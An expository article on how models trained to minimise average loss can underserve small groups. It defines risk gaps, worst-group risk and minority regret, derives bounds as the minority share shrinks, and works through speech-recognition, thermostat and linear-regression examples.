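# How badly a single model trained to minimise average loss can serve a small group

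## Average loss, group risk and what counts as a gap

Developers usually train one machine-learning model on data from everyone it will serve, and they train it to minimise its average error. Each case counts equally in that average, so a group that supplies one twentieth of the cases carries one twentieth of the weight. If the group's speech, faces or opinions differ from the majority's in ways that matter for the task, the model can have a low error rate overall and a high one within the group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) called this representation disparity in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and cited reports of it in face recognition, language identification, academic recommender systems and automatic video captioning. The same weighting applies to reward models, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers and then use to train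 chatbots.

How badly a model trained to minimise average loss serves a small group depends partly on what is measured. Two people can agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether there is a gap if they define a gap differently.

### From one error to an average

A speech recogniser might serve two groups of users, a majority who speak with one accent and a minority who speak with another. The *loss* on a single dictated sentence is a number that measures the error in the transcript, here the fraction of words that are wrong. The *group risk* is the expected loss over all the sentences that members of a group dictate, and the *aggregate risk* is the expected loss over the whole population.

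Before training, the developer fixes a *model class*, the set of models from which training may choose, such as every setting of the weights in a neural network of a given size. Nobody can compute the aggregate risk exactly, because that would require every sentence anyone will ever dictate. The developer instead collects recordings with correct transcripts and looks for the model in the class with the lowest average loss on them. This standard procedure is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM).

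Write α for the *minority share*, the fraction of the population that belongs to the smaller group. For any model f,

R(f) = α · R_min(f) + (1 − α) · R_maj(f).

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, start from a version of this identity for any number of groups, weighting each group's risk by its share of the population. Suppose the minority is 5% of users, its risk is 0.40 and the majority's is 0.05. The aggregate risk is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0675. A developer who looks only at that figure will think the recogniser gets about 93 words in 100 right, even though it gets four words in ten wrong for minority speakers.

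The identity also fixes a rate of exchange. With α at 0.05, a cut of 0.01 in the majority's risk lowers the average by 0.0095, and it takes a rise of 0.19 in the minority's risk to cancel that. So if some change to the model helps the majority by one point and harms the minority by eighteen, the average improves and ERM favours the change. (Whether such changes are available, and how far they can go, is a further matter.)

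ERM weights each group by its share of the training data, which may not match its share of the population. For this reason, Rolf and colleagues distinguish a group's prevalence in the population from its allocation in the data set. If minority speakers are 5% of users but supply 1% of the recordings, training weights the majority's average loss 99 times as heavily as the minority's, instead of the 19 times that population shares would give.

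The identity also requires a group's loss to be the average of its members' losses, a property that Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, call decomposability. The fraction of wrong words per sentence has this property. The false positive rate, the share of actual negatives that a classifier marks as positive, lacks it because the weight of one mistake depends on how many negatives there are. A population's false positive rate is still an average of its groups' rates, but each group is weighted by its share of the negatives rather than its share of the people.

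### Four measures of a shortfall

Hashimoto and colleagues define representation disparity as a low aggregate risk together with a high worst-group risk, where the high risk is due to a group with a small share. They set no threshold for "low" or "high", so the term describes a pattern but doesn't measure its severity. The definition also requires the group's smallness to be part of the reason for its high risk, and error rates alone cannot establish that.

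The simplest measure is the *risk gap*, the minority's risk minus the majority's under the same model. For the recogniser, this is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. Dividing the two risks instead gives a *risk ratio* of 8, which is easy to quote but can mislead. Risks of 0.08 and 0.01 also have a ratio of 8, though the minority there loses only seven more words in a hundred than the majority. The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or correct words. The recogniser transcribes 0.60 of the minority's words correctly and 0.95 of the majority's, a ratio of about 0.63, which sounds much milder than "eight times the errors". The difference is 0.35 in both cases, and only its sign changes.

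*Worst-group risk* is a model's highest group risk, 0.40 in the example. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that it equals the highest aggregate risk the model could have under any mixture of the groups, since the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst-served group. A developer can close the risk gap by levelling down, that is, by degrading the majority's service, but this never lowers the worst-group risk.

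None of these measures accounts for how low the minority's risk could have been. *Minority regret* does. It is the minority's risk under the shared model minus the lowest risk that any model in the class would give that group. If the best recogniser in the class for the minority accent would get 12% of words wrong, the minority's regret is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. If even the best would get 38% wrong, regret is 0.02, and sharing a model has done the group almost no harm. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, built a training method on regret. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, call the same quantity excess loss and use it for hospital patients who have had different tests.

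A single model cannot always give every group low regret. Rothblum and Yona describe two groups and a class of linear classifiers. Each group has a classifier that sorts it almost perfectly but does badly on the other group. If one group is small, the large group's classifier can satisfy the usual standard of learning, which depends only on aggregate loss. The small group then has high regret, and no single classifier would serve it well without harming the large group. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) makes the general point that a model class may contain no single model with low risk for every group.

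One weakness of regret is that it depends on the model class. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to discriminate could pick a class that contains only bad models for a group, and regret would then be small even though the group was served terribly. Another weakness is that the best achievable risk is unknown in practice. Konti and colleagues estimate it for each group by training candidate models on part of the group's data and testing them on the rest. They then lower the estimate by a margin for uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would hide part of the shortfall. The margin is wider for groups with fewer patients, so regret is hardest to estimate for small groups.

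### Pooled models against separate ones

A developer can also test whether sharing a model widens a gap that would exist anyway, by training a *pooled model* on everyone's data and *separate models*, one for each group, and comparing the gap between groups in each case. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines the observed difficulty disparity as the absolute difference between the groups' expected risks under the pooled model. The expected difficulty disparity is the same difference when each group has its own model. The amplification of difficulty disparity is the first divided by the second, and a value above 1 counts as amplification. If separate recognisers would have risks of 0.15 and 0.05, the expected disparity is 0.10, so an observed disparity of 0.35 gives an amplification of 3.5.

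The idea comes from Bell and Sagun (2022), who deliberately used groups of equal size in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. They built an easy and a hard group from pairs of image classes, and trained networks on each group alone and on both together, for 30 such combinations. Compared with separate training, pooling the groups multiplied the accuracy gap by 1.19 (±0.12) for ResNet-18, a common image network, and by 0.84 (±0.04) for LeNet, a much simpler one. On photographs of faces, again with equal groups and matched ages, pooled training of ResNet-18 left the faces that annotators had labelled as black further behind almost every other group than separate training did. Pooling can therefore widen a gap even between groups of equal size, so amplification alone doesn't prove that group size is to blame.

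A factor below 1 does not show that the single model serves every group well. Bell and Sagun note that the simpler networks had poor accuracy across the whole data set, which may be why they did not amplify the disparity. Separate models are also an imperfect basis for comparison, because each learns from less data. In preliminary tests for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag tried a separate classifier for each group, and errors rose for both groups. A group's separately trained model can therefore be much worse for that group than the best model in the class. Regret is measured against that best model and can never be negative, whereas a comparison with a real separate model can favour pooling.

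### Cases that pull the measures apart

The table shows four invented cases, all with a minority share of 0.05. "Best" is the lowest minority risk that any model in the class could achieve.

| Case | Minority risk | Majority risk | Best | Aggregate risk | Risk gap | Ratio | Worst-group risk | Minority regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected minority | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0675 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
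| Noisy minority | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.0675 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Both badly served | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Majority worse off | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.3825 | −0.35 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The neglected minority and the noisy minority differ only in regret. Noise here means unpredictability that no model could remove, perhaps because the minority's recordings come from bad telephone lines or the people who transcribed them made mistakes. Agarwal and Zhang give a small example of what goes wrong when this distinction is ignored. One group's outcome is always 0.1. The other's is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its average is 0.5. The model must predict the outcome under squared-error loss, and the class contains only two predictions, 0.3 and 0.6. With 0.3, the risks are 0.04 for the predictable group and 0.29 for the noisy one. With 0.6, they are 0.25 and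 0.26. Minimising the worst-group risk means choosing 0.6, since 0.26 is below 0.29. Compared with 0.3, that lowers the noisy group's risk by 0.03 and raises the predictable group's by 0.21. Minimising the worst regret means choosing 0.3. The risk gap is an even worse criterion than the worst-group risk, because moving from 0.3 to 0.6 shrinks the gap from 0.25 to 0.01, almost entirely by harming the group that was doing well.

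Regret is not clearly the right measure, because minimising the worst regret can select the less attractive model. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which one model has a risk of 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, and another has a risk of just over 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The second model is plainly more attractive, since it cuts the second group's risk by more than half and barely raises the first group's. But the first group's regret is measured against a third model, which has zero risk for that group and which hardly anyone would want, because its risk for the second group is 1. This makes the second model's worst regret slightly higher than the first model's, so the first is selected.

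Noise can also make pooling look good. Subramonian and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits in two colours, with wrong labels on 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When each colour had its own model, the green model performed much worse because it had learned from noisier labels. The pooled model performed about equally well on both colours because the cleaner red data helped it with the green digits. Their theory measures a model's error against the true relationship between input and label, so it includes the harm noisy labels do in training but not the error that noise would add in any test.

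When the model serves both groups equally badly, the risk gap is zero and the ratio is 1. There is no representation disparity either, because the aggregate risk is high. Yet 28 points of the minority's risk are avoidable, and anyone who reports only a difference between groups will miss this.

The larger group can get the worse predictions, as in the last row. Chen and colleagues predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Men made up 67% of the data and had the higher overall error rate, by about 0.085 (±0.069). They also had the higher estimated noise. One method put the unavoidable error between 0.10 and 0.19 for men and between 0.04 and 0.07 for women. Which group does worse also depends on the loss. Men had more false positives (0.111 against 0.033), while the estimated false negative rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier missed, was higher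 for women (0.448 against 0.388, with overlapping margins of error). When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest loss, although they made up 3.4% of the sample and White patients about 71%.

### Noise, bias and variance

If a group's size is only one of several influences on its risk, it helps to separate that risk into components. Chen and colleagues use three, following an older decomposition for single predictions.

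*Noise* is the error that would remain under the ideal prediction from the available inputs. To define the other components, imagine training the recogniser many times, each time on a fresh sample of recordings, and taking the typical prediction over all those runs (the mean for squared loss, the majority vote for right-or-wrong loss). *Bias* is the loss of that typical prediction measured against the ideal one. *Variance* is the average loss of the individual runs measured against the typical prediction, in other words the scatter that comes from having drawn one sample and not another. For squared loss,

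group risk = noise + bias + variance,

with each term averaged over the group's members. The expected gap between two groups is then the difference in noise plus the difference in bias plus the difference in variance. These differences can have opposite signs and cancel, so a zero gap does not mean that the groups are alike in any of the three respects.

The loss is a simple sum of noise, bias and variance only for squared loss. For right-or-wrong loss, the formula needs weights on noise and variance. Where the typical prediction is wrong, variance is subtracted, because a training run that departs from that prediction may give the right answer. The weight on noise depends on how often the trained models agree with the ideal prediction.

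Group size can affect both variance and bias. Chen and colleagues connect sample size with variance, because with few minority recordings, the model's behaviour on that accent depends heavily on which recordings are in the sample. They trace differences in bias to a model class that is too rigid to fit both groups. Here a small *share* of the data can matter even when the *number* of recordings is enormous. Suppose the data are unlimited but only 5% come from the minority. Variance nearly vanishes, but the majority still has nineteen times the minority's weight in the average loss. If no model in the class suits both accents, training settles near the majority's best model and the minority is left with the bias. More data in the same proportions would not reduce it. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes this effect for classifiers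 that do not receive the group as an input. Even in large samples, the boundary between positive and negative predictions follows the larger group and can cut through the smaller group's positive cases.

The number of training examples from a group affects variance, and the group's share of the training data affects bias. Neither affects noise, but better inputs can reduce it because noise is defined relative to the inputs. Konti and colleagues prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has additional recorded tests, that group's lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's, provided the model can ignore the extra tests. Chen and colleagues show that without better inputs, groups that differ in noise can have equal expected risks only if someone adds bias or variance, making predictions for at least one group worse than they could be.

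Two of Chen and colleagues' data sets show why the split is useful. In a set of 13,244 book reviews, 18% concerned books by women, and the squared error in predicting the rating was 0.358 for those reviews against 0.224 for books by men. This is probably a case of a neglected minority. When Chen and colleagues fitted curves to the error as the training set grew and extended them to unlimited data, the two groups' errors were nearly the same (0.0013 and 0.0011), which leaves little room for a difference in noise. In the census data, the difference in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the fitted curves still left a difference of about 0.04 at unlimited data, and 0.08 for false positives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such extrapolations are fragile, and they have no general method for measuring noise when the inputs are complex.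 Still, more reviews of books by women would probably help a great deal, while more census records of the same kind would help only up to a point.

### Small groups and rare classes

In this literature, "minority" can refer to a small group or a rare answer, which causes confusion. *Group imbalance* means that one set of people or sources supplies few of the cases, while *class imbalance* means that one of the answers is rare. For the speech recogniser, an uncommon accent is an example of group imbalance, and an uncommon word is an example of class imbalance. Anyone who says the uncommon word risks an error, but errors due to the accent fall on the same people every time they speak.

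Ma and colleagues separate the effect of group size from that of the proportion of positive labels by dividing the data into four cells, one for each combination of group and label. Either can differ between groups while the other stays the same. They prove that, under stated conditions, a difference in either one can create a gap in true positive rates, even for a classifier that is optimal for the pooled distribution.

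Experimenters often mix the two kinds. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) uses "minority" both for a class of images cut to as few as 50 examples and for high-income women in a data set about people, a group defined by sex and income together that makes up 3% of the training data. In Waterbirds, a popular benchmark of bird photographs, the smallest subgroup has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Yang and colleagues list the data set as having group imbalance, class imbalance and a misleading correlation between the two, so a high error on those 56 images is weak evidence about the effect of small size alone.

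Groups can also be imbalanced when classes are balanced. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) considers data in which every class has the same number of examples, but one class contains a rare kind of case that isn't labelled as such. A developer who balances a speech data set so that each word occurs equally often may leave the accents as imbalanced as before.

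## How large the gap can become as the minority shrinks

With unlimited data and computing time, a developer could find the model in the class with the lowest aggregate risk. None of the minority's errors would then come from scarce recordings or unfinished training, and any harm from sharing the model would come from how much weight each group gets in the average. A few lines of algebra show how large that harm can be, and a problem small enough to solve by hand shows how close a model can come to the limits.

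### Limits on the minority's risk and regret

A loss such as the fraction of wrong words is never negative, so the minority's part of the average cannot exceed the whole. In symbols, α · R_min(f) ≤ R(f), and therefore

R_min(f) ≤ R(f) / α.

If losses cannot be negative, a group's risk is at most the aggregate risk divided by the group's share. This bound holds for every model, whether or not training would produce it. If the aggregate risk is 0.01, a minority with a share of 0.2 has a risk of at most 0.05. The bound rises to 0.20 for a share of 0.05, and to 1 for a share of 0.01. A recogniser that gets one word in a hundred wrong overall could therefore get every word wrong for one user in a hundred, provided it made no mistakes for anyone else. To keep the same bound for a group half the size, the developer has to halve the aggregate risk.

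That limit covers all of the minority's error, including error that no model could avoid. A limit on regret needs a comparison between two models. Let f be the model with the lowest aggregate risk and g the model in the class that is best for the minority. Since f has the lowest aggregate risk,

α · R_min(f) + (1 − α) · R_maj(f) ≤ α · R_min(g) + (1 − α) · R_maj(g).

Collecting the minority's terms on the left and dividing by α gives

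R_min(f) − R_min(g) ≤ ((1 − α)/α) · (R_maj(g) − R_maj(f)).

The left side is minority regret. The last bracket is the extra risk the majority would bear if everyone used the minority's best model. The multiplier (1 − α)/α is the rate of exchange described earlier, and it rises from 1 at a minority share of 0.5 to 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01. It only scales the majority's extra risk, so if the minority's best model adds no risk for the majority, minority regret is zero however small the minority is.

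An example with two candidate models shows that no tighter bound holds in general. Suppose that α is 0.01. Model A has a risk of 0 for the minority and 0.02 for the majority, and model B has a risk of 0.98 for the minority and 0.01 for the majority. The aggregate risk is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for A and 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0197 for B, so training selects B. Compared with A, B lowers the majority's risk by only 0.01 but raises the minority's by 0.98. The two models would tie if B's minority risk were 0.99, which is exactly the bound (99 × 0.01).

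The multiplier grows without limit as α falls, but regret need not, because a separate limit on it doesn't depend on α. Let h be the majority's best model. The aggregate risk of f is no higher than that of h, while the majority's risk is at least as high under f as under h. The minority's risk therefore cannot be higher under f than under h, however small the minority is. If several models tie for the majority's best, h can be whichever of them suits the minority best. Regret is at most the smaller of the two limits, and for a tiny minority that is usually the one set by how badly h would serve it.

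Training rarely finds the exact minimum. If it stops at a model whose aggregate risk is ε above the minimum, the same algebra adds ε/α to the first regret bound. When the minority share α is 0.01, an excess aggregate risk of 0.001, which few developers would notice, raises the bound on minority regret by 0.1.

### The minority's risk never falls as its share falls

These limits loosen as α falls, but a loose limit does not prove that the risk itself goes up. For that, compare the models that training would choose at two different shares. Minimising the aggregate risk is the same as minimising w · R_min + R_maj, where w = α/(1 − α) is the minority's weight relative to the majority's. Let f₁ be the best model at a smaller weight w₁ and f₂ the best at a larger weight w₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

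w₁ · R_min(f₁) + R_maj(f₁) ≤ w₁ · R_min(f₂) + R_maj(f₂)

w₂ · R_min(f₂) + R_maj(f₂) ≤ w₂ · R_min(f₁) + R_maj(f₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the majority's terms and leaves

(w₂ − w₁) · (R_min(f₂) − R_min(f₁)) ≤ 0.

Since w₂ is larger than w₁, the minority's risk under f₂ cannot exceed its risk under f₁. Shrinking the minority's share therefore never lowers its risk, and the same argument with the groups swapped shows that it never raises the majority's. The proof holds for any type of model and any shape of loss.

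It follows that the risk gap never narrows as the minority shrinks. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove this directly for a case in which one feature always agrees with the correct label in the majority and always contradicts it in the minority. When the majority supplies 90% of the data, that feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so a model can lower its average loss by relying on it. Their proof doesn't use the feature, though, and it works for any two groups. They add that if the two groups have equal risks at equal shares, the absolute size of the gap can't shrink either. Without that condition it could, because a majority that was worse off at equal shares would start with a negative gap, which would move towards zero before it became positive.

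The minority's risk never falls as its share shrinks, but it can stay flat for long stretches and then jump suddenly. In the two-candidate example, training chooses model A as long as the minority's share is above about 0.0101, and the minority's risk is zero. Just below that share, training chooses model B, and the risk jumps to 0.98.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions for new rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. When two large groups together made up 90% of the labelled rows and two small groups made up the rest, accuracy was about 66% on average across the four groups and about 31% in the worst one. The theorem does not strictly apply, since TabPFN was pretrained on other data and does not minimise the average loss on these rows. But TabPFN's attention, a fixed amount spread over the labelled rows, offers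 a view of the mechanism. In the median majority case, 97% of the attention went to rows from the same group, compared with only 23% in the median minority case.

### A limit from the spread of losses

The regret bound requires knowing how the minority's best model would perform, and hardly anyone does. A different bound needs only the spread of individual losses under the model already in use. Let R be the aggregate risk and V the variance of the loss over the whole population. Let I equal 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. The minority's excess over the average is then the population mean of (loss − R) · I, divided by α. Because loss − R averages to zero, replacing I by I − α changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, which here are √V and √(α(1 − α)). Dividing by α gives

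R_min(f) − R(f) ≤ √( ((1 − α)/α) · V ).

If losses across the population have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average loss of a group that makes up half the population can exceed the overall average by at most 0.1. The limit rises to 0.3 for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and to 0.995 for one that makes up 1%. The risk gap, which is the minority's average loss minus the majority's, equals the minority's excess over the overall average divided by 1 − α, where α is the minority's share of the population. The gap is therefore at most √(V / (α(1 − α))), where V is the variance of the losses.

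Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, derive a slightly weaker bound, √(V/α). They start from the fact that the variance of individual losses is at least the variance of the group averages. With two groups, the variance of the averages is a sum of two terms, and they drop the term for everyone outside the group in question. Keeping it gives the sharper bound, which is much lower for a group with half the population (√V instead of 1.41 √V) but almost the same for a group with 1% (9.95 √V instead of 10 √V).

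The bound covers even groups nobody has identified, because the individual losses are enough to calculate how badly any group of a given size could be doing. However, it is exact only when everyone in a group has the same loss. Khani and colleagues give an example in which people differ in colour, height and whether they wear a hat. People with hats have a loss of 1 and people without have a loss of 0, so the average loss and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Groups defined by colour and height have exactly the average loss, yet the bound would allow such a group, if it contained half the population, a loss 0.5 above average. If only certain attributes matter, one can average the losses of people who share those attributes before taking the variance. Khani and colleagues call the result coarse loss variance, and in this example it is zero for colour and height.

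Discrepancies in very small groups are also hard to measure. Khani and colleagues prove that if every group counts equally, no estimator can reliably find the largest discrepancy over all possible groups from a reasonable number of cases, because a badly served group can be too small to show up in the sample. They therefore multiply each group's discrepancy by its share of the population raised to a power k. Under their guarantee, halving the error of the estimate takes about 16 times as much data when k is 1, and about 64 times as much when k is ½, which gives small groups more influence and corresponds to the variance bound.

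### One number for two groups

How much of the permitted harm occurs in practice depends on the problem. In the simplest problem with a real conflict, the model must give everyone the same number θ, but the correct value differs between two groups. Hashimoto and colleagues use a version where these values are −1 and 1. More generally, let the majority's value be 0 and the minority's be Δ. An office thermostat poses the same problem when most people want 20 degrees and a few want 24.

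Under squared loss, the aggregate risk is α(Δ − θ)² + (1 − α)θ², and setting its derivative to zero gives θ = αΔ, the average of everyone's values. The dial moves from the majority's value towards the minority's by exactly the minority's share. With a minority of 10%, it stands at 20.4 degrees. The minority is then a distance (1 − α)Δ from its value and the majority a distance αΔ, so

minority's excess = (1 − α)²Δ²

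majority's excess = α²Δ²

risk gap = (1 − α)²Δ² − α²Δ² = (1 − 2α)Δ².

A group's "excess" is its loss above what it would have with its own number, so the minority's excess is its regret. If individuals vary around their group's value, the variation raises each group's risk but doesn't change the excess or the chosen number.

In the table, the entries for squared loss are multiples of Δ², and those for absolute loss are multiples of Δ.

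| Minority share α | Minority's excess, squared loss | Majority's excess, squared loss | Gap | Ratio | Aggregate excess | Minority's excess, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 81 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 | 0.0099 | 1 |

Under squared loss, the gap approaches Δ² as the minority shrinks, which is the loss the minority would have if the dial were set to the majority's value. Cutting the minority from half the population to a tenth produces 80% of the largest possible gap, and cutting it by another factor of ten adds only 18 points. The ratio of the minority's excess to the majority's, ((1 − α)/α)², grows without limit, mainly because the majority's excess approaches zero. The minority's excess hardly changes between the last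 two rows. If each group also had unavoidable noise of 0.1Δ², the ratio of the two risks could never exceed 11.

As the minority shrinks, the aggregate excess, α(1 − α)Δ², falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, even though service to the minority gets worse. A developer who compared two markets by average loss alone would think the one with the smaller minority had the better thermostat.

The multiplier bound is very loose here. When the minority's share is 0.01, the bound allows a regret of about 99Δ², a hundred times the true figure. The majority's own best model sets a limit of Δ², and the minority's regret is within 2% of that. Each group loses Δ² if the dial is set to the other's value, so their stakes are equal. The multiplier bound becomes tight only when the majority saves very little and the minority loses a great deal, as in the two-candidate example.

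### Gradual and sudden neglect

The last column of the table shows no gradual decline. With absolute loss, the aggregate risk is α(Δ − θ) + (1 − α)θ for any θ between the two values. This is a straight line in θ, and when α is below one half it is lowest at θ = 0, so a minority of 49% gets the same treatment as a minority of 1%. At exactly one half, every θ between the two values has the same aggregate risk, so no single θ minimises it. Hashimoto and colleagues point to this jump at one half as a basic weakness of estimating a median, which is what minimising absolute loss does.

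The contrast comes from how quickly a person's loss changes as the prediction moves. Under squared loss, the rate of change is twice the distance from the person's value. When θ is close to the majority's value, a small move towards the minority barely raises each majority member's loss but lowers each minority member's loss much more. Some movement from the majority's value towards the minority therefore always reduces the average loss, however small the minority is. Under absolute loss, the rate of change is 1 at every distance. A small move towards the minority raises each majority member's loss by as much as it lowers each minority member's, so the average loss is lowest at the majority's value.

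Other powers of the distance show how gradual the decline can be. If the loss is |error|^p with p above 1, the best θ satisfies

(Δ − θ)/θ = ((1 − α)/α)^(1/(p − 1)).

For a minority of 1%, θ lies 18% of the way from the majority's value to the minority's when p = 4, 1% of the way under squared loss (p = 2), and 0.01% of the way when p = 1.5. As p approaches 1, the decline in θ as the minority shrinks turns into a jump. As p grows, θ approaches the midpoint between the two values. A more sharply curved loss thus protects a small group with a large error, but it equally protects any isolated case with a large error, including a wrongly recorded one.

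The jump is less abrupt if majority members differ among themselves, though the minority hardly benefits. Suppose everyone in the minority wants a higher temperature than anyone in the majority. If the minority is 10% of the population, the overall median is at the majority's 55.6th percentile instead of its 50th. The dial moves slightly but stays within the majority's range, and the setting is the same whether the minority wants 24 degrees or 40.

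A loss with an upper limit must flatten out at some distance. Beyond that point, a group gains nothing from a small move in its direction and stops influencing the result. Suppose the loss is the squared distance up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the minority's share is 0.4. The best θ is still 0.4Δ as long as Δ² is below 1.67. Just below that point, the minority's loss is 0.6 and the majority's is 0.27. Just above it, moving θ to the majority's value gives a lower aggregate risk, and the minority's loss becomes 1 and the majority's 0. Right-or-wrong loss is more extreme still, because a near miss counts as much as a wild error, so a compromise helps neither group.

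If no loss can exceed 1, neither the gap nor the regret can exceed 1, and the multiplier bound provides no information once it passes 1. If the loss has no upper limit, the gap has none either. Under squared loss, for example, the gap in the thermostat problem is (1 − 2α)Δ², which grows without limit as the groups move apart for any fixed minority share α below one half.

Under logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training classifiers and language models, the gap can grow without limit as the minority shrinks, even if the disagreement between the groups stays the same. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose that the correct answer to a question is always "yes" for the majority and always "no" for the minority, and that the model must give the same probabilities for everyone. Aggregate risk is lowest when the model gives "yes"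 a probability of 1 − α, where α is the minority's share. The minority's loss is then ln(1/α), which is 0.69 at a share of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, and rises without limit as the share approaches zero. The simple bound R/α is close to this loss, at 5.6 for a share of 0.01. If the model then has to give one answer instead of a probability, it answers "yes" for everyone once the minority's share drops below one half. The minority's error rate therefore jumps from 0 to 100% at that point, while its logarithmic loss rises gradually.

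### Linear regression and the trade-off curve

A single number is an unusually crude model, but the same formulas reappear in linear regression, where the model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study two groups with different true coefficients and one shared model. They mention lending as a setting where this arises, because the usual reading of American credit law rules out separate models by race or sex. Let b_min and b_maj be the groups' true coefficients and b the shared ones. A group's risk under squared loss is its noise plus a squared distance:

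R_g(b) = noise_g + (b − b_g)ᵀ S_g (b − b_g).

S_g is a matrix of the average squares and products of the group's inputs. It makes an error in a coefficient count for more if the group's values of that input are large. The coefficients with the lowest aggregate risk are

b = (α S_min + (1 − α) S_maj)⁻¹ (α S_min b_min + (1 − α) S_maj b_maj).

If the groups have the same S, the matrices cancel and b = α b_min + (1 − α) b_maj. This has the same form as the thermostat example, with Δ² now equal to (b_min − b_maj)ᵀ S (b_min − b_maj), and every entry in the squared-loss columns of the table still applies.

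When the two groups' inputs differ, a group's influence on the shared model no longer equals its share of the data. Suppose there is one input, and a minority of 10% has an average squared input nine times the majority's. The minority's influence on the coefficient is then 0.1 × 9, equal to the majority's 0.9 × 1, so the shared coefficient lies exactly halfway between the two true ones. The minority's excess loss is still nine times the majority's, because the same error in the coefficient adds more loss when inputs are larger. Fallah and colleagues conclude more generally that weighting the two groups' risks equally need not put the shared coefficients midway between the groups' own.

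The whole range of possible compromises can be drawn as a curve, with the minority's risk on the horizontal axis and the majority's on the vertical. Each model is a point, and the *trade-off curve* consists of the points at which neither group's risk can go down without the other's going up. For the thermostat, and for regression with equal S, the curve has a simple equation:

√(minority's excess) + √(majority's excess) = Δ.

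Changing the weight on each group's risk traces a curve of the two groups' risks, running from the model that is best for the minority to the one that is best for the majority. Fallah and colleagues prove that in regression with at least two inputs, if the groups' coefficients differ, raising the weight on one group's risk strictly lowers that risk and strictly raises the other group's. The curve bends inwards with no straight stretches, so each weight selects a different point. In general, the minority's risk never falls as its share shrinks, but it can stay the same. Under Fallah and colleagues' conditions, it always rises.

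ERM selects the point where the curve's slope is −α/(1−α). At a share of 0.05, the slope is −1/19, so a small cut in the minority's risk from that point would raise the majority's by about one nineteenth as much. As the minority shrinks, the chosen point moves towards the flat end of the curve, where a large cut in the minority's risk would raise the majority's only slightly. In the thermostat problem with a share of 0.01, moving the dial from 0.01Δ to 0.1Δ would lower the minority's excess by 0.17Δ² and raise the majority's by 0.01Δ², a ratio of about 17 to 1. ERM does not make this move because, at this share, average risk falls only if the minority's reduction is more than 99 times the majority's increase.

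The average is a poor guide to position on this curve. For any setting θ of the thermostat, the aggregate excess is α(1 − α)Δ² + (θ − αΔ)², so small departures from the best setting, θ = αΔ, barely affect it. With a minority of 5%, moving θ from 0.05Δ to 0.1Δ raises the aggregate excess from 0.0475Δ² to 0.05Δ², while the minority's excess drops from 0.90Δ² to 0.81Δ². Fallah and colleagues find the same pattern when the shared coefficients come from a limited sample. The sampling error raises the aggregate risk in proportion to its square, but shifts risk between the groups in proportion to its size. Two developers with different samples could therefore report nearly the same average and leave the minority with noticeably different risks.

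Fallah and colleagues also let the weight on a group's risk differ from the group's share of the data. A developer can then collect more minority data without giving the minority more weight. The extra data brings the estimate closer to the intended point on the curve, and that point does not move because the weights stay the same.

Fallah and colleagues show that moving along the curve leads to equal risks if the difference in noise between the groups is no larger than the loss the less noisy group would suffer under the other group's best model. If the minority's noise exceeds the majority's by more than that, the minority has the higher risk even under its own best model. No weighting can then close the gap, and the risks can be equalised only by levelling down.

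### No change helps everyone

If a model has the lowest aggregate risk in its class, no other model in the class can lower one group's risk without raising another's. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) state this as a lemma about the ERM solution in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Aggregate risk is the average of the group risks, weighted by each group's share, so a model with a lower risk for one group and no higher risk for any other would have a lower aggregate risk than the ERM solution, which is impossible. The argument works for any number of groups, provided none has a share of zero.

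With two groups, any change that lowers the minority's loss must raise the majority's. The lemma doesn't determine the size of that increase, which can be very small, as the flat end of the trade-off curve shows. It also gives no reason to prefer ERM's solution to other compromises. In the regression problem, every point on the curve has the same property, including those reached by giving the minority ten times its share of the weight.

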